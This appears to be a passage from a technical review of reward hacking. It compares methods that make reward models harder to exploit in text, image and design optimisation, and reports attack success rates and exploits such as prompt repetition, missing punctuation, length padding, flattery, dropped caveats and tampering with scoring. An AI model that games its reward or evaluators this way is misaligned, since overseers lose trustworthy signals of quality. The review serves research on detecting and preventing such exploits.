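
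Better data may bring similar robustness without these methods. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as the researchers know, without adversarial training. Simple edits succeeded against the 3-billion-parameter model 57.3% of the time, gradient-guided swaps 68.3% and masked-model swaps 89.7%. The combined model was clearly better only against inserted sentences, which succeeded 0.03% of the time compared with 0.56%. However, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was easier to attack than the 3-billion one on all four tests, so robustness at one size does not guarantee it at another.

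The size of the search also affects the results. For a document retriever trained on simple edits at high strength, the attack succeeded 9% of the time with a limit of 128 steps and 78% of the time with a wider search of 512 steps. A developer who ran only the smaller search would have greatly overestimated the retriever's robustness.

### Policies trained on the combined reward models

Tamber and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as policies, each paired with a reward model of the same size. They compared an ordinary reward model with combined ones at medium and high strength, using KL coefficients β of 0.01 and 0.02. Each training step used 128 prompts with four responses per prompt, and each run went through the prompts once.

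Policies trained on combined reward models tended to drift less from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence per token. Drift was greatest with the ordinary reward model and smallest with the high-strength one.

For the 8-billion-parameter policies, Gemini 3 Flash compared answers to prompts from WildBench and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks with 1,774 prompts in total. It compared each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

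| Reward model | β | Against the starting model | Against the policy from the ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 55.5 to 39.2 | |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 52.5 to 40.3 | |
| Combined, medium | 0.01 | 57.5 to 38.4 | 46.3 to 42.6 |
| Combined, medium | 0.02 | 55.4 to 37.4 | 46.1 to 39.9 |
| Combined, high | 0.01 | 57.7 to 37.3 | 46.5 to 42.5 |
| Combined, high | 0.02 | 55.1 to 37.1 | 45.8 to 38.9 |

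All four direct comparisons favour the combined reward models, by small but statistically significant margins. The judge rated each pair from −2 to 2, with 1 meaning "slightly better", and the average advantage was 0.07 at β = 0.01 and 0.10 at β = 0.02. The medium and high strengths did not differ significantly.

### Other explanations for the gain

A policy may drift less because it is learning more slowly, so lower drift does not by itself show that a reward model has fewer exploits. Tamber and colleagues ruled out smaller scores as a cause of slow learning by rescaling each reward model's scores and then normalising the advantages in every batch. But a reward model that misses real differences in quality could also slow learning, since its scores would push the policy in less consistent directions. Drift per token is also an incomplete measure if response lengths differ. At 0.01 nats per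 token, a 300-token response contributes 3 nats and a 600-token response contributes 6.

Slower learning probably doesn't explain the judge's preference, though. With the ordinary reward model, the policy trained with the weaker KL penalty had an average rating of +0.29 against the starting model, compared with +0.21 for the one trained with the stronger penalty. Moving further from the starting model still seemed to help, so a policy that only moved less should have done worse.

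The same figures suggest that the policies had not yet reached the stage where true quality falls. Even with the ordinary reward model, training produced a policy that the judge preferred to the starting model, and loosening the penalty improved it further. The study has no curve of judged quality during training, so it cannot show whether combined training delays or softens the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. If the smoothness argument is right, the benefit should also be larger under stronger optimisation, but here the advantage was slightly smaller under the weaker penalty. The difference between 0.07 and 0.10 is too small to be strong evidence either way.

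Tamber and colleagues used only the combined models in reinforcement learning, so the improvement there could come entirely from either the edit penalties or the inserted sentences. A more accurate reward model could also explain part of it, as the medium-strength model had a lower validation loss than the ordinary one. But the high-strength model had a slightly higher loss and its policies did about as well, which Tamber and colleagues take as evidence that robustness itself helps.

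The published attack results for combined training are for reward models with 3 billion parameters, while the judged policies were trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models. Tamber and colleagues reused the training strengths they had tuned on the smaller model. Robustness varied unevenly with size in the Skywork models, so the larger reward models may have been more or less robust than the smaller ones.

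The significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. When Ono and colleagues repeated ordinary training with three random seeds in each of six settings, the win rate against reference answers had standard deviations of 2.3 to 6.5 points. In Tamber and colleagues' study, combined training raised the win rate against the starting model by only 2.0 to 2.9 points. Ono and colleagues' results may have been more variable because they used smaller policies that overoptimised heavily, but repeated runs would still be needed to confirm a gain this small.

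The judge's ratings are also in doubt, because a language model may overrate the same kinds of answer as the reward models do. Tamber and colleagues report a case where GPT-5.1 gave the top relevance rating to a medical passage with a hostile instruction inserted at the start. Human ratings would be a more independent check.

The set-up also favoured smoothing because the policies trained on the same prompts as the reward models, and each of those prompts had labelled responses. A policy's answers to new prompts could lie much further from any labelled response.

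### Related experiments

Ono and colleagues trained policies past the point where quality falls, though they did not smooth a reward model. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, ordinary training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's win rate, as judged by the gold model, from 37.8% to 26.9%. SignCert-PO, which down-weights responses whose advantage could easily change sign, raised it to 48.6%. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gold score under ordinary training peaked at about 100 nats. That peak was below SignCert-PO's final score, so stopping ordinary training at its best point would not have matched SignCert-PO. They chose every method's settings by its gold-model win rate, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

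They also found that responses with a more robust advantage sign were more likely to have the same sign under the gold model. The same measure of robustness predicted stability under noise in the input embeddings, so scores that are sensitive to small input changes may be wrong more often. But when a response scores close to the group average, its sign is easy to flip and easy to get wrong, whether or not the reward model is smooth.

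Several other methods share part of the approach:

- Ackermann and colleagues found that gradient regularisation of the policy gave a higher win rate than a KL penalty, with a GPT model as judge. They also found a correlation between the size of the gradient and the accuracy of the reward model.
- *HARVE* (2026) edits the final weight vector w of a reward model. It uses examples of known exploits to find the directions in the hidden state associated with them, then removes the part of w that lies along those directions. The score becomes flat in the chosen directions and keeps its slope in the others. The method improved robustness in eight reward models on a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs.
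- *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026) fine-tunes a reward model on response variants that it scores inconsistently. The paper reports that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average and that the quality of the generated text held up under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Preserving quality is a weaker result than preventing a decline that would otherwise have occurred.

No one appears to have independently replicated Tamber and colleagues' study. No one seems to have published results from training a policy against a text reward model that uses an explicit penalty on its input gradient, Lipschitz-constrained layers, or scores averaged over noisy copies of the input.

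An input-gradient penalty would test the hypothesis most directly. Each update would take more compute because it requires differentiating through the gradient, but embedding perturbation is only a rough substitute because the model can widen its margins instead of becoming smoother. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) addresses how to train networks with constrained layers, but nobody seems to have used such a network as a reward model.

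Averaging requires no new training method, but it multiplies the number of scores the reward model must compute. With 128 prompts and four responses each, one training step requires 512 scores. Averaging each over 100 noisy copies would raise this to 51,200. A researcher could first test averaging with best-of-n, which requires no policy training.

No frontier developer appears to have publicly reported whether input smoothness reduces reward hacking in its own training runs. The closest work from a large developer is *reWordBench*, which has co-authors at Meta but did not test its paraphrase penalty in reinforcement learning.

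## Smoother scores for images and other continuous inputs

The smoothness hypothesis suits images better than text because distances between images are easier to interpret. Pixel values can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and viewers cannot see very small changes. The true reward is therefore almost constant in the immediate neighbourhood of any image, and a large change in score there is almost certainly an error. However, images that look almost the same can also be far apart in pixel values. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, for example, changes many pixel values, so a smooth score may still differ between the two versions.

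Image generators can also be optimised more directly. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Some training methods compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels and pass it back through some of these steps to the generator's weights. Each update then pushes the images in the direction that raises the score fastest, whether or not this makes them better.

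Suppose the gradient of the score at some image has length 50. Moving the image a distance of 0.1 along the gradient raises the score by about 5. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If the move is spread evenly across them, each value changes by about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 1/35 of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

### High-frequency noise from an image reward

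Exploits of an image reward model can be visible in the images themselves. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to score high on ImageReward, a reward model trained on human judgements of images. Two methods that follow the score's gradient, ReFL and DRaFT, often produced over-detailed images with fine, grainy noise. ReFL raised the average score from 0.17 to 1.29, the highest of the five methods tested, but human raters ranked it fourth. They ranked the researchers' own reinforcement learning method first, although its average score was only 0.85. That method uses the score but not its gradient.

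Zhang and colleagues suggest that direct access to the gradient makes reward hacking more likely. The comparison with DRaFT supports this better than the one with ReFL, because DRaFT scored almost the same as their method (0.82) but ranked only third. However, their method also kept training on the original image data, which DRaFT did not. Without that training, their images became grainy too, so gradient access may not be the main cause.

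### Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, keep the gradient but take it from a flattened score. Their method, RSA-FT, replaces the score of an image y with the lowest score within a radius ρ:

min r(x, y + ε) over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ ≈ r(x, y − ρ · g/‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the image. The approximation takes one step of length ρ in the direction in which the score falls fastest. For a small ρ, the result is about r(x, y) − ρ‖g‖, so the method charges each image for the local slope of the score. With ρ = 0.01, an image where the gradient has length 50 loses 0.5 points, and one where it has length 5 loses 0.05.

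RSA-FT also perturbs weights, but these are the diffusion model's weights. The reward model stays unchanged throughout. Each training step works as follows:

1. Generate an image with the current weights φ.
2. Compute the image shift, which has length ρ and points against the score's gradient.
3. Compute a similar shift of length ρ_w for the weights, against the gradient of the score with respect to φ.
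4. Generate the image with the shifted weights, add the image shift and score the result.
5. Use the gradient of that score to update the original weights φ.

Only the image shift concerns input smoothness. The weight shift favours flat optima in the policy's weights, much like the gradient regularisation of Ackermann and colleagues.

Taking the minimum removes narrow errors more thoroughly than averaging does. In the earlier example of responses along a line, the exact minimum over a window of width 1 removes the spike entirely, while the wide bump keeps its full height and narrows from a width of 4 to 3.

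To test the premise, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT against the reward model HPSv2. They tracked the score's sharpness, meaning the average drop from the ordinary to the flattened score, and rated the images with two reward models not used in training, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This is weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate. Kim and Sim also chose the one-step measure of sharpness because it correlated best with generalisation, which probably inflates the correlations.

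### Scores on the trained and held-out reward models

The main experiments added RSA-FT to four training methods that use the score's gradient. The tested version of DRaFT passes the gradient through only the last denoising step, and AlignProp passes it through a random number of final steps. ReFL stops denoising early and estimates the finished image directly. DRTune does the same, but uses gradients from a tenth of the steps, spread over the whole process. All four methods used HPSv2 as the training reward. The table gives average scores on HPSv2's test prompts, without and with RSA-FT.

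| Diffusion model and training | HPSv2 (optimised) | PickScore (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |
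| Stable Diffusion XL, untuned | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| ReFL | 31.21 → 32.66 | 22.66 → 23.08 | 1.039 → 1.111 |
| DRTune | 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.78 → 22.94 | 1.095 → 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, untuned | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.37 → 22.41 | 1.151 → 1.168 |
| DRTune | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.162 → 1.212 |

Kim and Sim report conflicting ImageReward values for two of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 results with RSA-FT. The table uses the values from their test of the separate components, while their main results give 0.903 for ReFL and 1.452 for DRTune. On a fourth diffusion model, Flux.1-dev, scores again rose on all three reward models, but only slightly.

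Adding RSA-FT never lowered the held-out scores, but this doesn't establish that it reduced exploitation. In most rows, ordinary training had already raised the held-out scores above those of the untuned model, so there was little sign of reward hacking. The clearest exceptions are the PickScore results for AlignProp and for both methods on Stable Diffusion 3. On Stable Diffusion 3, RSA-FT brought PickScore back almost exactly to the untuned model's level.

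RSA-FT also raised the optimised score in every row. A method that only removed undeserved gains should lower that score or leave it unchanged, so RSA-FT probably also makes training more effective. In the most extreme case, AlignProp, ordinary training raised HPSv2 by only 1.4 points, compared with 8.5 with RSA-FT, so the held-out scores may have risen simply because RSA-FT made the training work.

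A fairer test would compare held-out scores at the same optimised score. Kim and Sim did not run one, but some of their results come close. On DrawBench, another set of prompts, ordinary ReFL with Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 31.08 on HPSv2, and DRTune with RSA-FT scored 31.16. Their held-out scores were almost identical, at 21.57 and 21.52 on PickScore and 0.536 and 0.540 on ImageReward. With Stable Diffusion XL, ordinary DRTune scored 32.36 on HPSv2 and ReFL with RSA-FT scored 32.66. The RSA-FT model scored 0.30 higher on PickScore and 0.016 higher on ImageReward. Both pairs compare different training methods, so they can only suggest that the benefit of RSA-FT at a given optimised score is modest or absent.

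### The image shift on its own

When Kim and Sim tested the two shifts separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image shift alone raised ImageReward with all four training methods. With AlignProp, for example, the image shift raised it from 0.032 to 0.453, the weight shift to 0.511, and both together to 0.528. With DRTune, however, either shift alone lowered PickScore slightly, from 21.91 to 21.83. On Stable Diffusion 3 with DRTune, the weight shift alone scored 32.01 on HPSv2 and 22.48 on PickScore, higher than the full method's 31.86 and 22.41. Much of RSA-FT's benefit may therefore come from flat optima in the policy's weights.

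The radius of the image shift is also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the norm covers the whole image, ρ = 0.01 changes each value of a 512 × 512 image by about 0.00001, or a 350th of an 8-bit step. A shift this small can remove only very narrow spikes in the score. On Stable Diffusion 3, raising ρ to 0.1 lowered PickScore to 22.25, below the 22.33 reached with no shift, perhaps because the one-step approximation becomes less accurate over longer distances. Kim and Sim compared values of ρ on the test prompts they also used for the main results, which may slightly exaggerate those results.

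Keeping the policy close to its starting point does not fully explain how RSA-FT works. Kim and Sim measured the difference between tuned and untuned images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. RSA-FT reduced the FID from 76 to 49 with ReFL but raised it from 89 to 93 with DRTune.

Kim and Sim acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on other reward models, which are imperfect proxies for human preference. All three reward models may also overrate the same artefacts. The human study is a more independent check, but it had only 17 annotators. The annotators compared images with and without RSA-FT from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, each trained with ReFL and DRTune. They preferred RSA-FT's images in 57% to 65% of cases for visual quality and 57% to 68% for matching the prompt. Kim and Sim describe the study as supporting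 evidence that lacks the statistical power for firm conclusions.

### Images from a robust classifier

RSA-FT leaves the reward model unchanged because Kim and Sim consider it impractical to train a robust one, which would need a more expressive model and more labelled data. Image classifiers show what robust training can achieve. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on images altered to raise its loss, each by a Euclidean distance of at most 3 for ImageNet. That limit is 300 times the radius in RSA-FT, if both use the same pixel scale. They then changed the pixels of blurry random images to maximise the classifier's score for a chosen class.

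This procedure produced recognisable animals and objects with the robust classifier, whereas with an ordinary classifier it produces meaningless changes too small to see. The search could move up to 40 units from the starting image, about 13 times the radius used in training, so the benefit extended well beyond the region training covered. This is probably the most vivid evidence for the smoothness hypothesis, because strong optimisation against a learned score produced roughly what the score was meant to measure.

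The quality measures gave conflicting results, however. On ImageNet, the images scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on the Inception Score (259 against 233), which is higher when a separate classifier labels images confidently. They scored much worse on FID (36.0 against 7.4), where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other models too. The held-out reward models that Kim and Sim used could be fooled in the same way.

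Robust training also did not correct a wrong association. One classifier trained this way to tell horses from zebras apparently linked horses with blue sky, so an attempt to turn an image of a zebra into one of a horse did not work as intended. Because the sky is a large, visible feature, a score can rise smoothly as more of it appears.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) builds on the main result by using a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model. Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, but *MAGIC* (2022) reports that a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against smaller perturbations, can keep high accuracy and still generate images.

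### Designs optimised against a learned scorer

*RoMA* presents a method that smooths a learned scorer before and during a search for designs, and tests the method on six tasks involving proteins, molecules, superconductors and robots. Before each search step, the method reduces the size of the score's gradient at the current design, with a penalty for changing the score itself. Each run produced 128 designs, which a simulator or a separate pretrained model then evaluated.

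*RoMA*'s best design averaged a normalised score of 1.705 across the tasks, compared with 1.237 for plain gradient ascent and 1.687 for the strongest rival. Its median design led the strongest rival by more, at 1.103 to 0.960. *RoMA* claims the best result on four tasks and second place on the other two, but it counts results within one standard deviation of the best as ties. By average score, it was first on three tasks and third or fourth on the rest. Plain gradient ascent slightly outperformed it on one robot task.

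As with RSA-FT, input smoothing was only part of the method. On a hopping-robot control task, smoothing the inputs with noise alone performed worst of the three versions tested. Training the scorer to also withstand worst-case changes to its weights improved performance considerably. Two later papers on the same problem, *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* and *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, also focus on sensitivity to the weights.

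### Gradient penalties in imitation learning

The strongest claim for smooth rewards comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert. In the adversarial version, a discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and its output becomes the agent's reward. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) limited the slope of this reward by adding a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss. They concluded that the method could not learn without such a constraint, at least on affordable hardware.

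*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) weakened that conclusion. After a much wider search over training settings, its agents learned efficiently in all of the same environments without any explicit regulariser on the discriminator. In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues replied that explicit smoothness constraints were always among the top performers in that study. They added that the methods that matched them, such as dropout and weight decay, encourage smoothness indirectly. A gradient penalty therefore seems useful, especially when a developer can't do much tuning, but it isn't strictly necessary.

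These results also concern a different problem from reward hacking. Blondé and colleagues show that steep changes in reward can compound over time in the agent's estimates of future reward and make learning unstable. Unlike a reward model that stays fixed during training, the discriminator keeps learning from the agent's latest behaviour, so it can correct an exploit soon after the agent finds it.

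### Which results apply to text

RSA-FT's image shift does not transfer directly to text. A tiny change to the pixels cannot spoil a good picture, so the lowest score within a tiny radius is a fair substitute for the original score. In text, a single edit can ruin a correct answer, so taking the minimum over all single edits would penalise good answers for mistakes they do not contain. A developer could take the minimum over paraphrases instead, but this requires reliable sets of paraphrases and scoring each paraphrase separately, whereas for an image a single gradient gives the approximate worst direction.

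The usual training methods for language models also do not pass the score's gradient into the policy. The policy learns only from the scores of responses it samples, so it is less likely to find a very narrow spike than an image generator that follows the gradient. If smoothing mostly removes narrow spikes, it should help less with text. Kim and Sim suggest extending their approach to reinforcement learning that uses only scores, and replacing the minimum with an average over noisy copies. These changes would suit language models better, although the noisy copies would still have to be meaningful text.

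To optimize proteins, which are discrete sequences of amino acids, *RoMA* trains one network to turn each sequence into a continuous vector and another to turn vectors back into sequences, then searches among the vectors. Its best proteins scored 3.36, compared with 2.89 for plain gradient ascent and 3.15 for the best protein in the data. *RoMA* attributes this gain partly to the vector representation, so smoothing alone does not explain it. A language-model policy generates tokens instead of searching a vector space, so developers would need a different training procedure to use this method.

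The weight shift in RSA-FT transfers more easily to text because a language model's weights are continuous too, and Ackermann and colleagues have tested a similar method on text. The limitation seen in the horse classifier also applies to text, for instance to a reward model that has learned to score long answers higher.

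## Exploits that lie far from the labelled responses

Smoothing mainly corrects scores close to responses that the reward model already scores accurately, so its benefit depends on where the exploits lie. A policy can earn an undeserved high score in at least three ways. It can make a small edit to an ordinary response, such as swapping a few tokens. It can produce a response unlike any in the training data. Or it can exploit a broad bias in the reward model, such as a bias toward longer answers or flattery.

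| Exploit | Source of the error | Likely effect of smoothing | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | The score rises steeply near a fairly scored response | Makes the rise smaller | Training on similar edits |
| Unusual response | The reward model extrapolates to text with no labels nearby | Limits the error only loosely, because the distance bound loosens with distance | Finding and labelling such responses, or keeping the policy away from them |
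| Broad preference | A feature such as length earns credit in every response | Little or none if the credit builds up gradually | Labels on responses where the feature and quality come apart |

These categories overlap. Removing all the punctuation from a 200-word answer takes about 40 deletions, so if each raised the score by only 0.05, the total gain would be 2 points. Adding a flattering sentence is a small edit, but it relies on a broad preference. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, training on inserted sentences almost eliminated the score gains from unrelated ones, but a flattering sentence that refers to the question might still raise the score.

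An agent that can act on its surroundings might also tamper with the scoring process, and no property of the function r can prevent that.

### A length bonus that smoothing cannot remove

Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly, except that it adds a bonus b for each of the response's n(y) tokens:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b · n(y)

With a bonus of b = 0.01 per token, 300 tokens of padding add 3 undeserved points and 3,000 tokens add 30. The overestimate has no upper limit if responses can be arbitrarily long. But inserting or deleting one token changes the bonus by only 0.01, so the bonus adds at most 0.01 per token edit to the Lipschitz constant. Testing single edits would therefore hardly reveal it.

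The smoothing methods described earlier do not prevent this exploit. Averaging the bonus over versions of a response that are a few tokens longer and a few tokens shorter leaves it unchanged, because the differences cancel. Taking the lowest bonus among all versions within ten tokens subtracts 0.1 from every response longer than ten tokens, so longer responses keep their full advantage. Reducing b tenfold would shrink the bonus at a fixed length, but a policy could recover the same gain with ten times as much padding.

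A KL penalty may stop the policy from padding its answers, depending on how often the starting policy writes long ones. Suppose the starting policy's lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 tokens, and true reward does not depend on length. At the KL-penalised optimum, the mean length becomes

1 / (1/200 − b/β)

With β = 0.5, a bonus of 0.001 per token raises the mean response length to 333 tokens, and a bonus of 0.002 raises it to 1,000. At 0.0025 the formula gives no finite mean, and only the developer's cap on length limits it. If the starting lengths instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a bonus of 0.002 adds only 10 tokens to the mean.

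Labels can correct the length bonus if annotators choose concise answers over padded ones. If annotators favour long answers, more labels will reinforce the bonus. The same applies to flattery if each compliment adds a little to the score.

### A policy trained to find bad responses with high scores

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, by researchers at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes a search for exploits that need not resemble any labelled response. The method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to produce responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low. With r₁ as the score from the model under attack and r₂ as the score from the other model, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the attacking policy receives

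r₁ − λ · r₂ if r₁ is above a threshold, and r₁ − C otherwise

The threshold is the starting policy's average score for the prompt, and C is a penalty large enough to make the search avoid responses that score below it. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second earns 21, while a response that scores 2 on both earns −18. The large λ therefore steers the search towards responses that the second model scores as bad, and away from responses that both models score as good but to different degrees.

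Disagreement between reward models is a poor predictor of quality among ordinary responses. In an experiment with a gold model, the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05 for the starting policy's responses, but −0.70 for the attacking policy's responses, where disagreement was much larger. This supports using disagreement to find extreme failures, but suggests that penalizing it throughout training would add noise.

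The researchers attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored a response above another that the judge preferred. Four people judged 50 pairs for each attack method, and two language models judged responses to 128 prompts.

| Reward model attacked | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B | Example of an exploit |
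|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

The 340-billion-parameter model was nearly as easy to exploit as the 70-billion-parameter one, so size alone did not protect it. The models also had different weaknesses, since attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. The researchers note that the low figure from the judge, Llama 405B, for the 70-billion-parameter model may mean that the judge was fooled too.

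Small edits did much worse in the same tests. Human judges found that replacing words with synonyms succeeded in 13% to 20% of cases. In the experiment with a gold model, synonyms succeeded in 19% of cases, but in none when success required a gold score at least 1.96 standard deviations below the starting policy's average. Adv-RM met that stricter criterion on every test prompt. A synonym rarely makes an answer that much worse, so the reward model's overestimate tends to be small. Tamber and colleagues had far more success with edits, but they started from responses that were already bad and allowed hundreds of changes.

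### Adding the exploits to the training data

Adv-RM turns each exploit into a training pair, with the exploit as the rejected response and an ordinary response with an above-average score as the preferred one. The method therefore needs no new human labels. The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs per round and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked, though a different search might still have found exploits.

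They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the new reward models. With an ordinary reward model, performance peaked at about 80 steps, while policies trained against the new ones kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps. In the gold-model experiment, Adv-RM raised the policy's best gold score only slightly, and its main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. A developer who could detect the peak and stop there would gain little from Adv-RM, but without a gold model the peak is hard to detect.

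Two rounds tripled the total computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on A100 processors. Adding more than about 1,000 exploits reduced the policy's performance, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety among the exploits. A simpler method, which adds responses to other prompts as rejected examples, was also a strong baseline, but training with it was still less stable.

This training doesn't limit how steeply the score can change. Learning to reject unpunctuated text may even make a reward model's score steeper around ordinary text. The longer runs therefore support labelling distant exploits but provide little evidence about smoothness.

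Adv-RM will also miss errors that both reward models share. If both give a bonus b for every token, each extra token changes the attacking policy's reward by b − 10b = −9b at λ = 10. The search then moves towards short responses and away from the padding an ordinary policy would exploit. In the gold-model experiment, responses grew little in length when policies were trained on the resulting reward models, so the method may help with length indirectly. But the researchers acknowledge that it can miss a bad response if all the reward models overrate it.

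### Variants generated with the reward model's own score

A cheaper search uses only one reward model and does not train an attacking policy with reinforcement learning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, call their version REFORM. To find bad responses with high scores, they start with a policy that has learned the opposite of the annotators' preferences, π⁻. At each step this policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search chooses the token yᵢ that maximises

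r(x, y₁…yᵢ) + α · log π⁻(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The first term raises the score and the second keeps the text fluent. A similar search uses a policy that follows the annotators' preferences to look for good responses with low scores. Both searches rely on scores for unfinished responses, which reward models seldom learn to score accurately. In Nikulkov's experiments, an ordinary reward model was barely better than chance halfway through a response.

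Pathmanathan and Huang applied the searches to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence training most. They kept the variants that reversed the reward model's ranking, added them to the data with the correct ranking and retrained the model. They trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on two sets of preference pairs about safety, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data (42,537 pairs) and PKU Beavertails (75,077 pairs).

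The robustness tests altered responses by making them more verbose, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy under these changes than the original ones, though not with capitalised words. On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell after retraining from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on Beavertails. With 512 test pairs per data set, these differences amount to 3 and 9 pairs, too few to establish a real loss.

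Policies optimised against the new Beavertails reward model produced text that a Gemini model rated slightly less harmful and that was about as fluent. This held for best-of-16 selection, reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on ranked pairs. Response variety changed slightly in both directions under reinforcement learning and fell slightly under direct preference optimisation. The reinforcement learning runs used early stopping, so they do not show how the reward model would perform under prolonged optimisation.

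The search found good responses with low scores more effectively than random changes or prompts to another language model did. It did only about as well as those simpler methods at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the ones a policy can exploit. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim robustness to every kind of rewording. They suggest that strong guarantees would have to apply in a model's internal space, where nearby points might represent variants of a response better than nearby strings do.

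### False authority, flattery and missing caveats

Broad mistaken preferences are easier to study with pairs of responses that differ in one chosen respect. RewardHackBench, introduced with *HARVE*, contains 1,203 such pairs, covering 13 patterns in five groups: unsupported claims of authority, broken reasoning, excessive agreement with the user, answers to a slightly different question, and polished writing that hides errors.

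For 784 of the pairs, two attorneys wrote or revised questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, and law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers were on average only 1% longer than the good ones. The other 419 pairs came from an existing instruction-following benchmark.

Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs. Some models did far worse when the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats. In those pairs, one model with 3 billion parameters preferred the good answer only 21% of the time, and one with 8 billion only 40%. Deleting a caveat may take only a few edits, but the error comes from a general preference for confident answers, which can affect every response.

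HARVE edits the final weight vector w, as described earlier. To find the directions to remove, the researchers took each model's three or four weakest patterns and selected the training pairs on which the reward model preferred the flawed answer. They averaged the difference between the two hidden states to get one direction per pattern. If P projects a vector onto the space that these directions span, the new weights are

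w′ = w − α · P · w

At α = 1, the score is flat in those directions, but the researchers used values from 1.10 to 2.50, which reverse the change in score. A movement that used to add 2 points would subtract 0.2 at α = 1.10 and 3 at α = 2.50. The edit therefore penalises features that the reward model used to favour.

On the patterns chosen for editing, the eight models preferred the good answer 62% of the time on average before editing and 86% after. Fine-tuning on the same benchmark's training pairs, mixed with general preference data, reached about 70%. The paper gives the average gain from editing as 21.1 points, but its results for the individual models average 24.0. It also claims that every model improved on the remaining patterns, but in its results three declined by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

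A single general style feature did not fully explain the mistaken preferences. The researchers estimated a style direction from the difference between the longest and shortest good answers. Removing this direction alone lowered performance on the chosen patterns by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the part of each pattern's direction that remained after taking out the style direction raised performance by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. Since the professional pairs have matched lengths, this test provides little evidence about whether the method would remove a length bonus.

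HARVE can correct only mistakes for which a developer already has examples, and nobody has trained a policy against an edited model. The reversed slope could also create new exploits. If the edited model penalises confident answers, for example, a policy might earn more reward by adding needless caveats, and the reward could keep rising with each caveat, as it does with added length under a length bonus.

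### Hacked responses as outliers

If reward hacking takes a policy far from ordinary responses, its outputs should stand out in the reward model's internal space. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* tests this with InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a vector s. Training encourages the vector to keep whatever predicts the annotator's choice and to discard everything else. The researchers measured how far each vector was from those of the starting policy's responses, which have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

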